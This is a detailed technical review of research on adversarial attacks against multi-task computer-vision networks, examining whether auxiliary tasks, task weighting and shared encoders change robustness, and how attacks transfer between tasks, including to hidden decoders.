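Ghamizi and colleagues repeated the Taskonomy experiments of Mao and colleagues with stronger attacks, larger budgets and bigger encoders. Extra tasks protected networks in some settings, but had no effect or made them more vulnerable in others. They say their results tone down the earlier claim without rejecting it. The paper's tables support this cautious reading better than some statements in its text do.

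### Norm, budget and encoder

The study covers 935 multi-task networks, each trained on a combination of the 11 Taskonomy tasks. In the base setting, the networks had a ResNet-18 encoder and equal task weights. The base attack was PGD with 25 steps and an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked either the main task alone or all tasks together, and recorded the main task's relative vulnerability. They then varied the norm, the budget and the encoder.

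Under l2 attacks, the results matched Mao and colleagues' prediction. Under l-infinity attacks, adding tasks did not reliably protect the networks, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them.

The contrast may come from the strength of the attacks rather than the norm, if the l2 attack really was as small as reported. The paper gives the same budget, 8/255, for both norms. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, so an attacker who spread an l2 budget of 8/255 evenly could change each value by only about a fiftieth of a brightness level. The l2 budget would have to be about 13.9 to allow a change of 8/255 in every value, as the l-infinity attack does. The theorem's linear approximation is also most accurate for tiny perturbations.

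The l-infinity budgets were 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels out of 255. Above 4, multi-task training gave no reliable protection. At 32, an attacker can shift every pixel value by about an eighth of its range, which people would probably notice. The result at 8 counts more against the earlier claim because 8/255 is a common budget. The wording also implies that the benefit was more dependable at 4/255, the budget Mao and colleagues used for their Taskonomy pairs.

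To test the effect of the encoder, Ghamizi and colleagues trained pairs of tasks on ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers, Xception and Wide-ResNet. No encoder made multi-task networks reliably less vulnerable. The paper's strongest evidence that extra tasks can do harm came from ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, where 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attacker targeted one task.

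One possible cause is that a larger encoder puts more of the network into the layers that all tasks share. *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, reports that sharing can undermine robustness because attacks transfer more easily between tasks. But a larger ResNet also differs in depth and clean accuracy, so the encoder test can't isolate the effect of sharing.

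### The 20 pairs under PGD

The paper reports full results for five tasks: segmentation, depth, Euclidean depth, surface normals and 3D edges. Depth is distance along the camera's viewing direction, and Euclidean depth is straight-line distance from the camera. The table gives each main task's relative vulnerability (lower is better) when PGD attacked that task alone.

| Main task | Trained alone | With segmentation | With depth | With Euclidean depth | With normals | With 3D edges |
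|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | – | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Depth | 5.61 | 5.74 | – | 5.28 | 6.88 | 6.41 |
| Euclidean depth | 6.40 | 5.93 | 6.14 | – | 7.12 | 8.31 |
| Surface normals | 10.82 | 7.43 | 9.48 | 8.93 | – | 9.08 |
| 3D edges | 22.57 | 12.93 | 19.29 | 18.44 | 15.16 | – |

In 11 of the 20 pairs, the multi-task network was less vulnerable than the single-task one. The text cites this table for a stronger claim, that the single-task network "is not more vulnerable" than the multi-task networks for any task. This is true for segmentation but false for surface normals and 3D edges, where every auxiliary task reduced vulnerability.

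If extra tasks made no difference, about 10 pairs would improve by chance. The total therefore supports "no reliable effect" much better than "more vulnerable".

The results differ considerably between rows, so the main task may matter more than whether a second one is added, although all four comparisons in a row again share one single-task baseline. Comparisons also share multi-task networks. With equal weights, the network for segmentation and depth is the same whichever task is called the main one, so 10 multi-task networks are enough for all 20 comparisons.

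When PGD attacked both tasks together, the count rose to 16 of 20. All four exceptions had segmentation as the main task. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* attributes the robustness of multi-task networks to the difficulty of attacking several tasks at once. But an attack on a summed loss can have little effect on one of the tasks, so some of the 16 successes may come from a poorly chosen attack direction.

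### The same pairs under stronger attacks

Ghamizi and colleagues also attacked these networks with APGD and their own attack, WGD. For each main task, the table shows how many of the four multi-task networks were less vulnerable than the single-task network.

| Main task | PGD, main task only | PGD, both tasks | APGD | WGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Depth | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
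| Euclidean depth | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Surface normals | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3D edges | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Total of 20 | 11 | 16 | 9 | 11 |

The totals for APGD and WGD are again close to 10, but the result for 3D edges is reversed. Under PGD, the network trained only for edges was the most vulnerable of the five, at 22.57, which on its own would suggest that any second task protects edge detection. Under APGD, the same network was the least vulnerable, at 81.77, compared with 135.4 to 171.8 for the others.

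A defender has to withstand whichever attack works best, so this comparison uses each network's highest vulnerability across single-task PGD, APGD and WGD. By this measure, 8 of the 20 multi-task networks were less vulnerable than the single-task network. That is slightly fewer than half, but too close to half to conclude that extra tasks help or hurt.

The tables list each single-task network twice under APGD, once beside the equal-weight networks and once beside networks with tuned weights. The two values should match, because a single-task network has no other task to balance against. But the edge network scored 81.77 and 68.06, a difference of 17%, and the Euclidean depth network scored 20.15 and 18.29. Under WGD, the two values agree to within half a percent. Small differences between single-task and multi-task networks under APGD may therefore be noise.

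Ghamizi and colleagues still conclude that well-chosen tasks help, but their APGD and WGD results don't show this. They say that for every single-task network in these results, at least one multi-task network is less vulnerable. With two attacks, two kinds of weighting and five main tasks, there are 20 cases to check, and the claim holds in 15. If auxiliary tasks had no effect, the single-task network would be the least vulnerable of five networks one time in five, so at least one of the other four would be less vulnerable in about 16 of the 20 cases.

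### Segmentation as a target and as a helper

When Ghamizi and colleagues added tasks one by one to the attack on their five-task network, segmentation increased vulnerability the most. They advise engineers to add tasks that are less vulnerable.

The pair results, however, support including segmentation. Across PGD, APGD and WGD, training with segmentation made the main task less vulnerable in 10 of 12 comparisons. It cut the vulnerability of surface normals by about 30% under each attack. Mao and colleagues also found segmentation to be the most useful auxiliary task.

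Almost nothing helped the networks with segmentation as the main task, so we leave them out for a fair comparison with the other auxiliary tasks. Among the remaining networks, Euclidean depth helped in 8 of 9 comparisons, depth in 7, 3D edges in 3 and normals in 2.

The two findings are compatible because the five-task experiment kept the network fixed and changed what the attacker targeted, while the pair experiment changed what the network learned. Training on segmentation can therefore give the encoder features that make depth or surface-normal predictions harder to disturb, even if segmentation adds a lot to the joint loss under attack.

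The advice to add less vulnerable tasks fits the pair results quite well, since segmentation and the two depth tasks have the lowest relative vulnerability and helped most often. However, five tasks are too few to establish a general rule.

### Tuned task weights and gradient masking

The researchers next asked whether better task weights would make multi-task networks more robust. They used weights that Taskonomy's creators had published for each combination of tasks. These weights were meant to improve performance on clean images.

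Under PGD, all 20 networks with tuned weights were less vulnerable than the single-task networks, compared with 11 of 20 with equal weights. The relative vulnerability of segmentation was 0.82 for the network trained on segmentation alone and between 0.52 and 0.58 for the four multi-task networks. The relative vulnerability of depth estimation trained with segmentation fell from 5.74 with equal weights to 1.25 with tuned weights.

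APGD and WGD removed most of this advantage. With tuned weights, the vulnerability of segmentation rose to between 0.88 and 0.94, about the same as for the single-task network. Over all tasks, 8 of the 20 networks with tuned weights beat the single-task network under APGD, and 11 did under WGD. In a direct comparison under APGD, tuned weights lowered vulnerability in 11 pairs, raised it in 8 and left one unchanged.

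Ghamizi and colleagues suspect *gradient masking*. For example, the loss might rise steeply towards one corner of the permitted region while small bumps cover the whole surface. At each step of PGD, the gradient would then depend mostly on the nearest bump instead of the overall slope, so the attack would wander and raise the loss only slightly. The network would look robust even though the permitted region contains a harmful perturbation. The gradient can also be so small that it rounds to zero, and then its sign gives the attack no direction.

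Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that many published defences for classifiers had worked this way and failed against attacks designed for them. An attack built with knowledge of the defence is called an *adaptive attack*. Researchers should test a new defence against one because standard attacks may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

Ghamizi and colleagues call both of their stronger attacks adaptive, but only WGD was designed to take task weights into account. APGD adapts its step size for any network. WGD's success is also weak evidence about the role of the weights, since WGD did far more damage than PGD even to single-task networks.

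A stronger attack should harm every network more, so higher vulnerability under APGD would suggest masking only if the rise were much larger for the networks that looked robust under PGD.

| Network | PGD | APGD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth alone | 5.61 | 23.88 | 4.3 |
| Depth with segmentation, equal weights | 5.74 | 17.17 | 3.0 |
| Depth with segmentation, tuned weights | 1.25 | 18.27 | 14.6 |
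| 3D edges alone | 22.57 | 81.77 | 3.6 |
| 3D edges with segmentation, equal weights | 12.93 | 135.4 | 10.5 |
| 3D edges with segmentation, tuned weights | 6.44 | 125.8 | 19.5 |
| Surface normals alone | 10.82 | 19.02 | 1.8 |
| Surface normals with segmentation, equal weights | 7.43 | 12.99 | 1.7 |
| Surface normals with segmentation, tuned weights | 6.61 | 12.35 | 1.9 |

The depth and edge networks with tuned weights fit this pattern, and so does the edge network with equal weights. If masking is the cause, then it isn't limited to tuned weights and could affect any comparison that relies on PGD. Surface normals don't fit the pattern, because the ratio hardly changes and the multi-task networks keep an advantage of about a third under both attacks. That advantage looks real, unless chance in training made the single-task network unusually vulnerable.

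It is less clear how the weights would cause masking. The paper's explanation for the PGD result is that the attacks target the dominant tasks and that tuned weights make those tasks less dominant. This could explain the result of a joint attack, where a small weight on the depth loss makes the attacker neglect depth. It can't directly explain the result of an attack on one task, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and multiplying a loss by a positive weight leaves every sign unchanged. The weights must have acted during training, by changing what the network learned.

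A researcher could compute perturbations on the single-task network and apply them to the multi-task network with tuned weights. If these perturbations did more damage than PGD run directly on the multi-task network, the multi-task network's gradients must have been misleading the attack.

### When a more accurate network looks more vulnerable

Relative task vulnerability can mislead when researchers compare two networks on the same task. For example, a single-task network's error might rise from 0.10 to 0.50 under attack, while a multi-task network's rises from 0.08 to 0.44.

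| | Clean error | Attacked error | Relative vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task network | 0.10 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Multi-task network | 0.08 | 0.44 | 4.5 |

The multi-task network is more accurate before and during the attack, but its score is higher, which is worse, because the denominator is its small error on clean images. Any reduction in that error raises the score.

The supplement to the paper by Mao and colleagues gives clean and attacked scores for 110 pairs. In one, training with surface normals as an extra task raised segmentation mIoU from 43.19 to 46.35 on clean images and from 13.36 to 16.63 under attack. The attack increased the error, 1 minus the mIoU, by 52.5% for the single-task network and by 55.4% for the multi-task one. The multi-task network is therefore more vulnerable by the relative measure, even though it is more accurate both on clean images and under attack.

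All 10 auxiliary tasks made segmentation more robust when measured by mIoU under attack, but only one did when measured by relative vulnerability. The choice of measure alone may therefore explain why Ghamizi and colleagues found that no auxiliary task helped segmentation against PGD.

Segmentation is a special case because its error can't exceed 1. A network with a clean mIoU of 43.19 has a relative vulnerability of at most 0.76, even if the attack destroys the segmentation completely. For a clean mIoU of 46.35, the limit is 0.86. These figures use the average mIoU, while Ghamizi and colleagues average over images. When an attack nearly destroys every segmentation, relative vulnerability mostly reflects which network was better on clean images.

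The choice of measure matters less for the other tasks. Of all 110 pairs, 88 improved by attacked score and 80 by relative vulnerability. Some tasks look better by relative vulnerability, such as image reconstruction, which goes from 3 improved pairs to 7. This is because several auxiliary tasks made its clean error worse, which enlarged the denominator of relative vulnerability.

Averaging the ratio over images also lets a single image with a very small clean error inflate the result. Suppose the error rises by 5 times its clean value on 99 images, and on one more image it rises from 0.001 to 0.300. The ratio for that last image is 299, which raises the average from 5 to 7.9. This could be why the values for 3D edges are so extreme, reaching 377.8 for one network under APGD. Dividing the average increase by the average clean error would avoid the problem.

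For an engineer choosing between two networks for a car, the error under attack matters more than how much the attack increases the error. Researchers could report both the clean and attacked errors, which would let readers compute either measure.

### Predicting robustness cheaply

The effect depends on which tasks are combined, so an engineer may have to train and attack many networks to find a good combination. Ghamizi and colleagues tested three ways to predict relative vulnerability with less computation.

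| Predictor | Target | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability after 50 epochs of training | Vulnerability after 150 epochs | 0.55 |
| Vulnerability with a ResNet-18 encoder | Vulnerability with a ResNet-50 encoder | 0.94 |
| Performance on clean images | Vulnerability | 0.98 |

The last figure would be convenient, because clean performance can be measured without an attack. But the reported p-values match a sample of 25 networks, which suggests that Ghamizi and colleagues combined all five main tasks in one calculation. Segmentation has a relative vulnerability below 1, while 3D edges are above 12. In a combined calculation, any quantity that separates these two tasks will correlate strongly with vulnerability, even if an engineer can't use it to choose an auxiliary task.

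In the paper's tables, vulnerability under PGD and vulnerability under APGD have a correlation of 0.83 across the 25 equal-weight networks, but −0.37 among the five edge networks alone. Five networks are too few for a firm estimate, but the high overall correlation clearly doesn't carry over to choosing a partner task for edge detection.

Mixing five tasks with different scales is a more likely explanation for the 0.98 correlation than dividing by the clean error. The division does link the two quantities, because for a given attacked error, a network with a lower clean error gets a higher vulnerability. But if this were the main cause of the correlation, engineers who followed the paper's advice to use clean performance as a guide to robustness would be picking the networks that look most vulnerable. The paper doesn't say whether a high value in this calculation means high accuracy or high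 error.

The 110 pairs from Mao and colleagues can also be used to test whether clean performance predicts performance under attack, one task at a time and without the ratio. For segmentation, the correlation between clean and attacked mIoU across the 11 networks is about 0.5, so clean performance was at best a rough guide. For depth, the correlation between clean and attacked error is about −0.5. The depth networks that did better on clean images tended to do worse under attack, and an engineer who chose one by its clean error would have picked the wrong network.

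The ResNet-18 predictor has the same weakness, because edges are probably more vulnerable than segmentation with either encoder. It also fits poorly with the finding that larger encoders changed the comparison between single-task and multi-task networks. Reporting the correlation separately for each main task would show how useful either predictor is.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used Taskonomy, a ResNet-18 encoder and l-infinity PGD, but many details differ.

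| | Mao and colleagues | Ghamizi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task weights | 1 for the main task, 0.1 or 0.01 for the auxiliary task, keeping the more robust | Equal, with tuned weights tested separately |
| Budget | 4/255 | 8/255, with tests from 4/255 to 32/255 |
| Attack on the main task | PGD, 50 steps of 1/255 | PGD, 25 steps of 2/255, plus APGD and WGD |
| Encoder | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, plus larger and different encoders |
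| Measure | Attacked mIoU or error | Increase in error divided by clean error |
| Improved pairs under PGD | 88 of 110 | 11 of the 20 pairs printed |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from counting different pairs by different measures. The five tasks in the tables of Ghamizi and colleagues form 20 pairs, all of which are among the 110 in the earlier study by Mao and colleagues. In that study, 16 of the 20 improved by attacked score and 14 by relative vulnerability. In the later study, 11 improved by relative vulnerability. With so few pairs and no repeated training runs, the difference between 14 and 11 could be chance. Mao and colleagues also chose between two auxiliary weights, which favoured their multi-task networks.

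Neither the norm nor the number of attack steps explains the remaining difference in results. Both groups used l-infinity attacks for these results, so the l2 finding doesn't account for the earlier study's success. The 50-step attack was also more thorough for its budget, since it could move a pixel value a total distance of 12.5 times the budget, compared with 6.25 times for the 25-step attack.

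The perturbation budget may better explain the disagreement between the two groups, which might not disagree at 4/255. Extra tasks might make the loss slightly less steep around the original image, which would help against small perturbations but not against larger ones.

Task weights could also matter. The earlier study used small auxiliary weights, so the second task could improve the shared features without competing much for them. With equal weights, the encoder has to learn features for both tasks, and performance on the main task may suffer.

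The earlier gains may have been partly due to gradient masking. In the later study, unequal weights also made every pair look better under PGD, but the advantage mostly disappeared under APGD. Mao and colleagues didn't use APGD. They ran MIM on Cityscapes, and the small advantage survived, but MIM, unlike APGD, has a fixed step size. They report no such test for the 110 Taskonomy pairs.

The large-encoder result needs a separate explanation because the earlier study has no comparable Taskonomy networks. The result could be a real effect of encoder size. Measuring relative vulnerability could also exaggerate the effect if extra tasks improved clean accuracy more in large networks than in small ones.

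One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Using the five shared tasks and a ResNet-18 encoder, a researcher would train the five single-task networks, the 10 equal-weight pairs, and each of the 20 ordered pairs twice, with auxiliary weights of 0.1 and 0.01. That makes 55 networks, or 165 with three training runs each, far fewer than the 935 in the later study. They would attack the main task of every network with PGD and APGD at 4/255 and 8/255, and report the errors with and without attack for each run.

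If the multi-task advantage held under APGD at 4/255 but vanished at 8/255, the attack budget would explain the conflict. If it appeared under PGD but vanished under APGD at both budgets, the cause would probably be gradient masking. If it appeared only with small auxiliary weights, the likely cause would be the weighting, and if it appeared in the attacked error but not in the ratio, the likely cause would be the choice of measure. Repeating the experiment with ResNet-50 would then test the effect of encoder size.

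Ghamizi and colleagues later added auxiliary tasks to adversarial training, in a method called GAT, and reported better robustness than with several methods that augment the training data.

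## Do attacks spread from one task to another through shared layers?

An attack on one task usually damages the others when the tasks share an encoder. In one study on NYUv2, the damage that spread from segmentation to the other tasks was about 20 times as large in a fully shared network as in separate ones. There is weaker evidence that a network becomes more vulnerable as its tasks share more layers.

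### How the damage travels

In a driving network, the segmentation and depth decoders both read the features E(x). A perturbation δ changes these features by

Δz = E(x + δ) − E(x)

When segmentation and depth share an encoder, a perturbation δ to the input image changes the shared features by Δz. Both decoders receive this change, even if the attacker computed δ from the segmentation loss alone. With separate networks, depth has its own encoder, which the attacker did not use to compute δ.

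A shared encoder gives the damage a route to the other tasks, but doesn't guarantee that they get worse. An attack on segmentation with a small l2 budget of ε follows the segmentation gradient, so it changes the depth loss by about

ε(g_seg · g_depth)/‖g_seg‖

If the two gradients are unrelated, the average change is close to zero. If they conflict, the depth map improves, as it did in the four-pixel example.

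Two tasks that share an encoder are more likely to have related gradients, because both gradients pass back through it. The gradient of task i's loss with respect to the pixels is gᵢ = Jᵀaᵢ, where J describes how the features respond to each pixel and aᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. Both tasks have the same J, so pixel patterns that the encoder amplifies strongly are prominent in both gradients.

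Attacks with larger perturbations may spread for a simpler reason. The decoders were trained only on features of ordinary images, so a large enough distortion in any direction may harm all of them.

### The transfer ratio

To measure the spread, Zhang and colleagues attack one task and divide the damage to each of the other tasks by the damage to the target. The average of these values is the transfer ratio:

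transfer ratio = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (damage to task j / damage to the target)

where n is the number of tasks and the sum covers every task except the target. Damage is the percentage by which a task's metrics worsen. For example, if an attack on segmentation worsens segmentation by 80%, surface normals by 20% and depth by 60%, the ratio is (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5.

They applied this to six NYUv2 networks whose encoders consist of five blocks of layers, using APGD attacks.

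| Encoder blocks shared | Segmentation attacked | Surface normals attacked | Depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (separate networks) | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 5 (fully shared) | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The ratio rises steadily for attacks on segmentation and less regularly for attacks on normals. For attacks on depth, the paper's text reports a rise from 0.08 to 0.15, but 0.08 is the ratio for the network with one shared block. The separate networks have a ratio of 0.10, so sharing adds only 0.05.

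The depth ratio understates the effect of sharing because the damage to depth itself also grew. Combining the ratios with the ARP values at 8/255, as in the earlier estimate for the depth attack, gives estimates of the damage to the target and to the other tasks. The paper does not report these estimates, which assume that both sets of figures come from the same networks and perturbation budget.

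| Task attacked | Damage to that task, separate | Damage to that task, fully shared | Average damage to the others, separate | Average damage to the others, fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 89% | 88% | 2% | 41% |
| Surface normals | 53% | 101% | 9% | 54% |
| Depth | 189% | 308% | 19% | 46% |

An attack on depth does more than twice as much damage to the other tasks when they share the encoder. The ratio of this damage to the damage to depth hardly reflects the increase, because the damage to depth is also much greater.

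Even when the attacker targeted only normals or only depth, the multi-task network lost more performance on that task than the separate network did. Segmentation lost close to the maximum of 100% in both networks, so it can't be used to compare them. One explanation is that the depth decoder relies on features that the encoder learned for other tasks, which gives the attacker more to manipulate. But the percentages are relative to each network's clean performance, so they would also be higher if sharing layers had made the multi-task network's clean predictions more accurate.

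### Which tasks share the layers

In three of the 25 NYUv2 networks, two tasks share the first two encoder blocks and the third task has its own encoder, which allows a cleaner test. If damage spreads through shared layers, attacking the third task should have about the same effect as attacking a separate network. The table gives the ARP for APGD attacks.

| Tasks that share two blocks | Segmentation attacked | Normals attacked | Depth attacked | All tasks attacked (DGBA) |
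|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | 23.52 | 75.62 | 87.58 |
| Normals and depth | 30.62 | 30.53 | 76.81 | 93.73 |
| Segmentation and depth | 37.53 | 25.86 | 100.49 | 108.60 |
| Segmentation and normals | 32.43 | 52.73 | 80.01 | 118.63 |

The results mostly fit the idea that attacks spread through shared layers. When the attacked task has its own encoder, the ARP stays within about 10% of its value for separate networks. The large increases all come from attacks on tasks that share layers, such as normals paired with segmentation, where the ARP more than doubles. But the ARP barely changes for some tasks that share layers, such as depth when it shares with normals.

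The choice of task pair also affects the joint attack. DGBA, which balances the tasks' gradients, reached an ARP of 93.73 on one network and 118.63 on another, although the tasks share the same number of blocks in both. Sharing a third block between normals and depth raised the lower value only to 94.44. Choosing which tasks share layers may therefore limit the spread more than sharing one block fewer.

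These effects also require very little sharing. The three networks have only 0.4% fewer parameters than the separate ones because the early blocks are small.

### Does more sharing make the network more vulnerable?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that networks with more sharing are more vulnerable. Under DGBA with APGD, the ARP rises from 87.58 for the separate networks to 108.57 for the fully shared one. All 24 networks with any sharing had a higher ARP than the separate ones.

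The fully shared network ranks only 15th of the 25 networks by ARP. The network with the highest ARP, 130.93, has 98% as many parameters as the separate networks. Its three tasks share the first block, and segmentation and normals also share the next two. Another network, with an ARP of 122.50, has 96% as many parameters as the separate networks, even though all its tasks share three of the five blocks. Parameter counts can therefore be a misleading measure of how much the tasks share.

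A fairer test groups the networks by how many blocks all three tasks share. The paper lists the layouts of 21 networks. The last column below uses each network's highest ARP across the paper's attacks at a budget of 8/255.

| Blocks shared by all three tasks | Networks | Mean ARP under DGBA with APGD | Mean ARP under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, fully separate | 1 | 88 | 89 |
| None, but two tasks share some | 5 | 106 | 108 |
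| 1 | 4 | 113 | 116 |
| 2 | 4 | 108 | 114 |
| 3 | 4 | 118 | 128 |
| 4 | 2 | 113 | 126 |
| 5, fully shared | 1 | 109 | 134 |

Under DGBA, vulnerability rises when the tasks begin to share layers but shows no clear trend as they share more. Under the strongest attack, it rises fairly consistently as the tasks share more layers, which supports the paper's conclusion better than the DGBA figures do. The fully shared network has the second-highest ARP of all 25 networks under this attack, behind one in which all tasks share four blocks, which has an ARP of 136.53.

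The strongest attack on both these networks targets only depth. Depth error has no upper limit, so the trend in the last column partly reflects how inaccurate an attacker can make the depth map. It isn't evidence that all three tasks become steadily easier to damage.

### The opposite result on Tiny-Taskonomy

The same study trained 15 networks for five tasks on Tiny-Taskonomy, where the comparison is reversed. All 14 networks that shared layers had a lower ARP under DGBA than the separate networks, and the fully shared network had the lowest.

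| APGD attack | Separate networks | Fully shared network |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation only | 245.25 | 227.99 |
| Surface normals only | 23.21 | 76.06 |
| Depth only | 117.83 | 103.84 |
| Keypoints only | 12.40 | 15.97 |
| Edges only | 11.37 | 21.87 |
| All tasks (DGBA) | 270.25 | 192.85 |

Attacks on normals, keypoints and edges did more damage to the fully shared network, and the ARP of the attack on normals more than tripled. Attacks on segmentation and depth did less damage to that network. Segmentation dominates the average because its loss rises so much.

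DGBA also exaggerates the gap between the separate and fully shared networks, because on the fully shared network it was weaker than attacking segmentation alone. With the strongest attack on each, the values are 282 for the separate networks and 231 for the fully shared one, a reduction of 18% instead of the 29% under DGBA.

The separate baseline itself may be unreliable. If the list of layouts follows the paper's usual task order, segmentation has its own separate encoder in seven of the partly shared networks. Attacking segmentation should then do about as much damage in these seven as in the separate networks, but the ARP was between 169 and 194, compared with 245 for the separate networks. Sharing can't explain this difference, because segmentation shares nothing in these seven networks. The difference must come from training, perhaps from chance, and it is large enough to account for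 most of the apparent benefit of sharing.

Even without that baseline, the data don't support the claim that more sharing increases vulnerability on Tiny-Taskonomy. Under the strongest attack, the fully shared network still has the lowest ARP of the 15, but only narrowly. The evidence that damage spreads between tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that more sharing generally increases vulnerability. Whether this spread makes the whole network more vulnerable depends on the tasks, the dataset and how researchers average the damage.

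### Driving perception

Early studies of driving perception tested whether attacks spread between tasks. Sobh and colleagues (2021) attacked one task at a time, and performance on the other tasks also fell, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues, 2024). UniNet (2021) also tested an attack on the sum of all task losses. According to Zhang and colleagues, this attack mainly degraded some of the tasks and left the others comparatively robust, which would be consistent with gradient dominance.

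*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* gives more recent figures on how attacks spread between separate networks, measured on BDD100K. It covers six object detectors and five instance segmentation networks, which outline each object individually. The 11 networks share no layers with each other, but several use the same encoder design. The attacks used 40 steps of PGD on 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255, twice the usual size.

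The table shows the mAP of five of the networks. The ResNet encoders are convolutional networks with 50 or 101 layers. Swin is a transformer, which uses attention to relate different parts of the image to one another.

| Network | Clean | ResNet-50 detector attacked | Swin detector attacked | ResNet-50 segmenter attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | 18.4 | 8.8 |
| Detector, Swin | 31.8 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 20.7 |
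| Segmenter, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 0.01 |
| Segmenter, ResNet-101 | 20.5 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| Segmenter, Swin | 21.0 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 9.7 |

The perturbation made for the ResNet-50 detector reduced the ResNet-50 segmenter's mAP by 92%. It reduced the Swin detector's mAP by only 47%, even though that network performs the same task as the attacked one. Having the same kind of encoder therefore mattered more than having the same task. Attacks also transferred between ResNets of different depths.

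Between the ResNet-50 models, attacks spread more strongly from the detector to the segmenter than the reverse. Attacking the detector reduced the segmenter's score by 92%, while attacking the segmenter reduced the detector's mAP by 71%. Matching encoders also made less difference with Swin than with ResNet. The Swin segmenter's score fell to 7.1 under an attack on the Swin detector and to 9.4 under an attack on the ResNet-50 detector.

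In a car, separate networks therefore give limited protection if they all use the same encoder design. The paper suggests that giving each task a different encoder may be safer, but even with a different encoder, the Swin segmenter lost 55% of its mAP to the attack on the ResNet-50 detector. Using different encoders would also take more computation than sharing one.

These results may not apply to a pair such as segmentation and depth, because detection and instance segmentation both have to find the same objects and so probably rely on similar features. The table also doesn't compare the attack with random noise of the same strength, so we can't tell how much of the Swin networks' drop in performance is due to the attack being deliberate.

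In a similar test in the NYUv2 study, Zhang and colleagues made perturbations on the fully shared network and applied them unchanged to seven others. The DGBA perturbations had an ARP of 25 on the separate networks and between 27 and 44 on the six partly shared ones. The paper gives the budget as 8/255, but its figures for the source network match its results for 4/255, so these values may be for the smaller budget.

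### Attacking a task the attacker can't see

Attacks can spread through a shared encoder, so an attacker can damage a task without access to its decoder. Zhe and colleagues describe a face recognition system at a building entrance that also estimates visitors' gender and age without telling them. The attacker knows the shared encoder and the decoders for the visible tasks, but lacks the hidden decoder and any labels for its task.

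The simplest method is to attack a visible task and rely on the spread. A more selective method makes use of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses its ability to do one task when engineers continue training it only on others. The attacker takes a copy of the encoder E and trains it further on the visible tasks alone, which gives a new encoder E′ that has partly forgotten the hidden task. The attacker then looks for a perturbation that makes the original encoder produce the forgetful encoder's features:

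minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E′(x)‖₂ over δ, within the perturbation budget

This version worked well only on tasks that the encoder forgot easily. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, it lowered the accuracy for "smiling" from 92.11% to 49.17% but didn't lower the accuracy for "black hair".

The stronger version pushes the features further in the direction of forgetting:

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − (E(x) + β(E′(x) − E(x)))‖₂ + γL_visible

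A β above 1 exaggerates the change that forgetting caused. The last term is the loss on the visible tasks, and keeping it low preserves their performance. The table shows results for ResNet-18 classifiers with a budget of 8/255, β = 20 and γ = 1. The first five tasks come from CelebA and the last three from DeepFashion, a clothing dataset. The third column averages over attacks on each visible task.

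| Hidden task | Clean accuracy | Hidden task, when a visible task is attacked | Hidden task, forgetting attack | Visible tasks, forgetting attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.66% | 62.81% | 37.44% | 99.76% |
| Wavy hair | 81.20% | 59.21% | 23.73% | 99.80% |
| Lipstick | 93.02% | 51.72% | 38.57% | 99.82% |
| Smiling | 92.11% | 68.34% | 30.59% | 99.82% |
| Black hair | 88.18% | 76.35% | 41.66% | 99.68% |
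| Clothing category | 81.83% | 52.15% | 18.88% | 93.15% |
| Sleeve length | 85.70% | 48.90% | 17.70% | 96.00% |
| Neckline | 70.88% | 43.92% | 29.33% | 97.28% |

Attacking a visible task lowered accuracy on the hidden task by 12 to 41 percentage points. The forgetting attack lowered accuracy much further, to below 50% on all five yes-or-no face tasks. It also worked when the attacker could see only the visible decoders' outputs, although accuracy on the hidden gender task then fell only to 49.54%.

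The network scored higher on the visible tasks under attack than on clean images. Zhe and colleagues attribute this to the attacker's extra training on data that the network's owner had not used. But the attacker also used the correct labels of the visible tasks to compute the perturbations, so the altered images may partly contain the right answers. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how well an attacker without those labels could hide the attack.

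So keeping a decoder secret is poor protection when the encoder is public. However, these experiments covered only classifiers and included no separate encoders for comparison.

### Attacks on public encoders

Several decoders that use the same unaltered public encoder work like a multi-task network, even if different companies trained them. Anyone can download the encoder and attack it.

Pulfer and colleagues attack the encoder with 50 steps of PGD, turning the image's features as far as possible from their original direction. No pixel value changes by more than about 8 levels out of 255, and the root mean square change is about 2.5 levels. They compare this with attacks on individual tasks, using the smallest version of the public encoder DINOv2 and decoders for classification and segmentation on Pascal VOC.

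| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Classification only | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation only | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Encoder features | 0.1 | 11.6 |

The attack on classification reduced segmentation performance 85% as much as a dedicated segmentation attack did. The attack on segmentation reduced classification performance 58% as much as a dedicated classification attack did. The feature attack, which targeted the image-patch features that both tasks depend on, harmed each task nearly as much as the attack designed for that task. Targeting the single feature vector that summarises the whole image was less effective, leaving classification at 7.9% and segmentation at 19.2.

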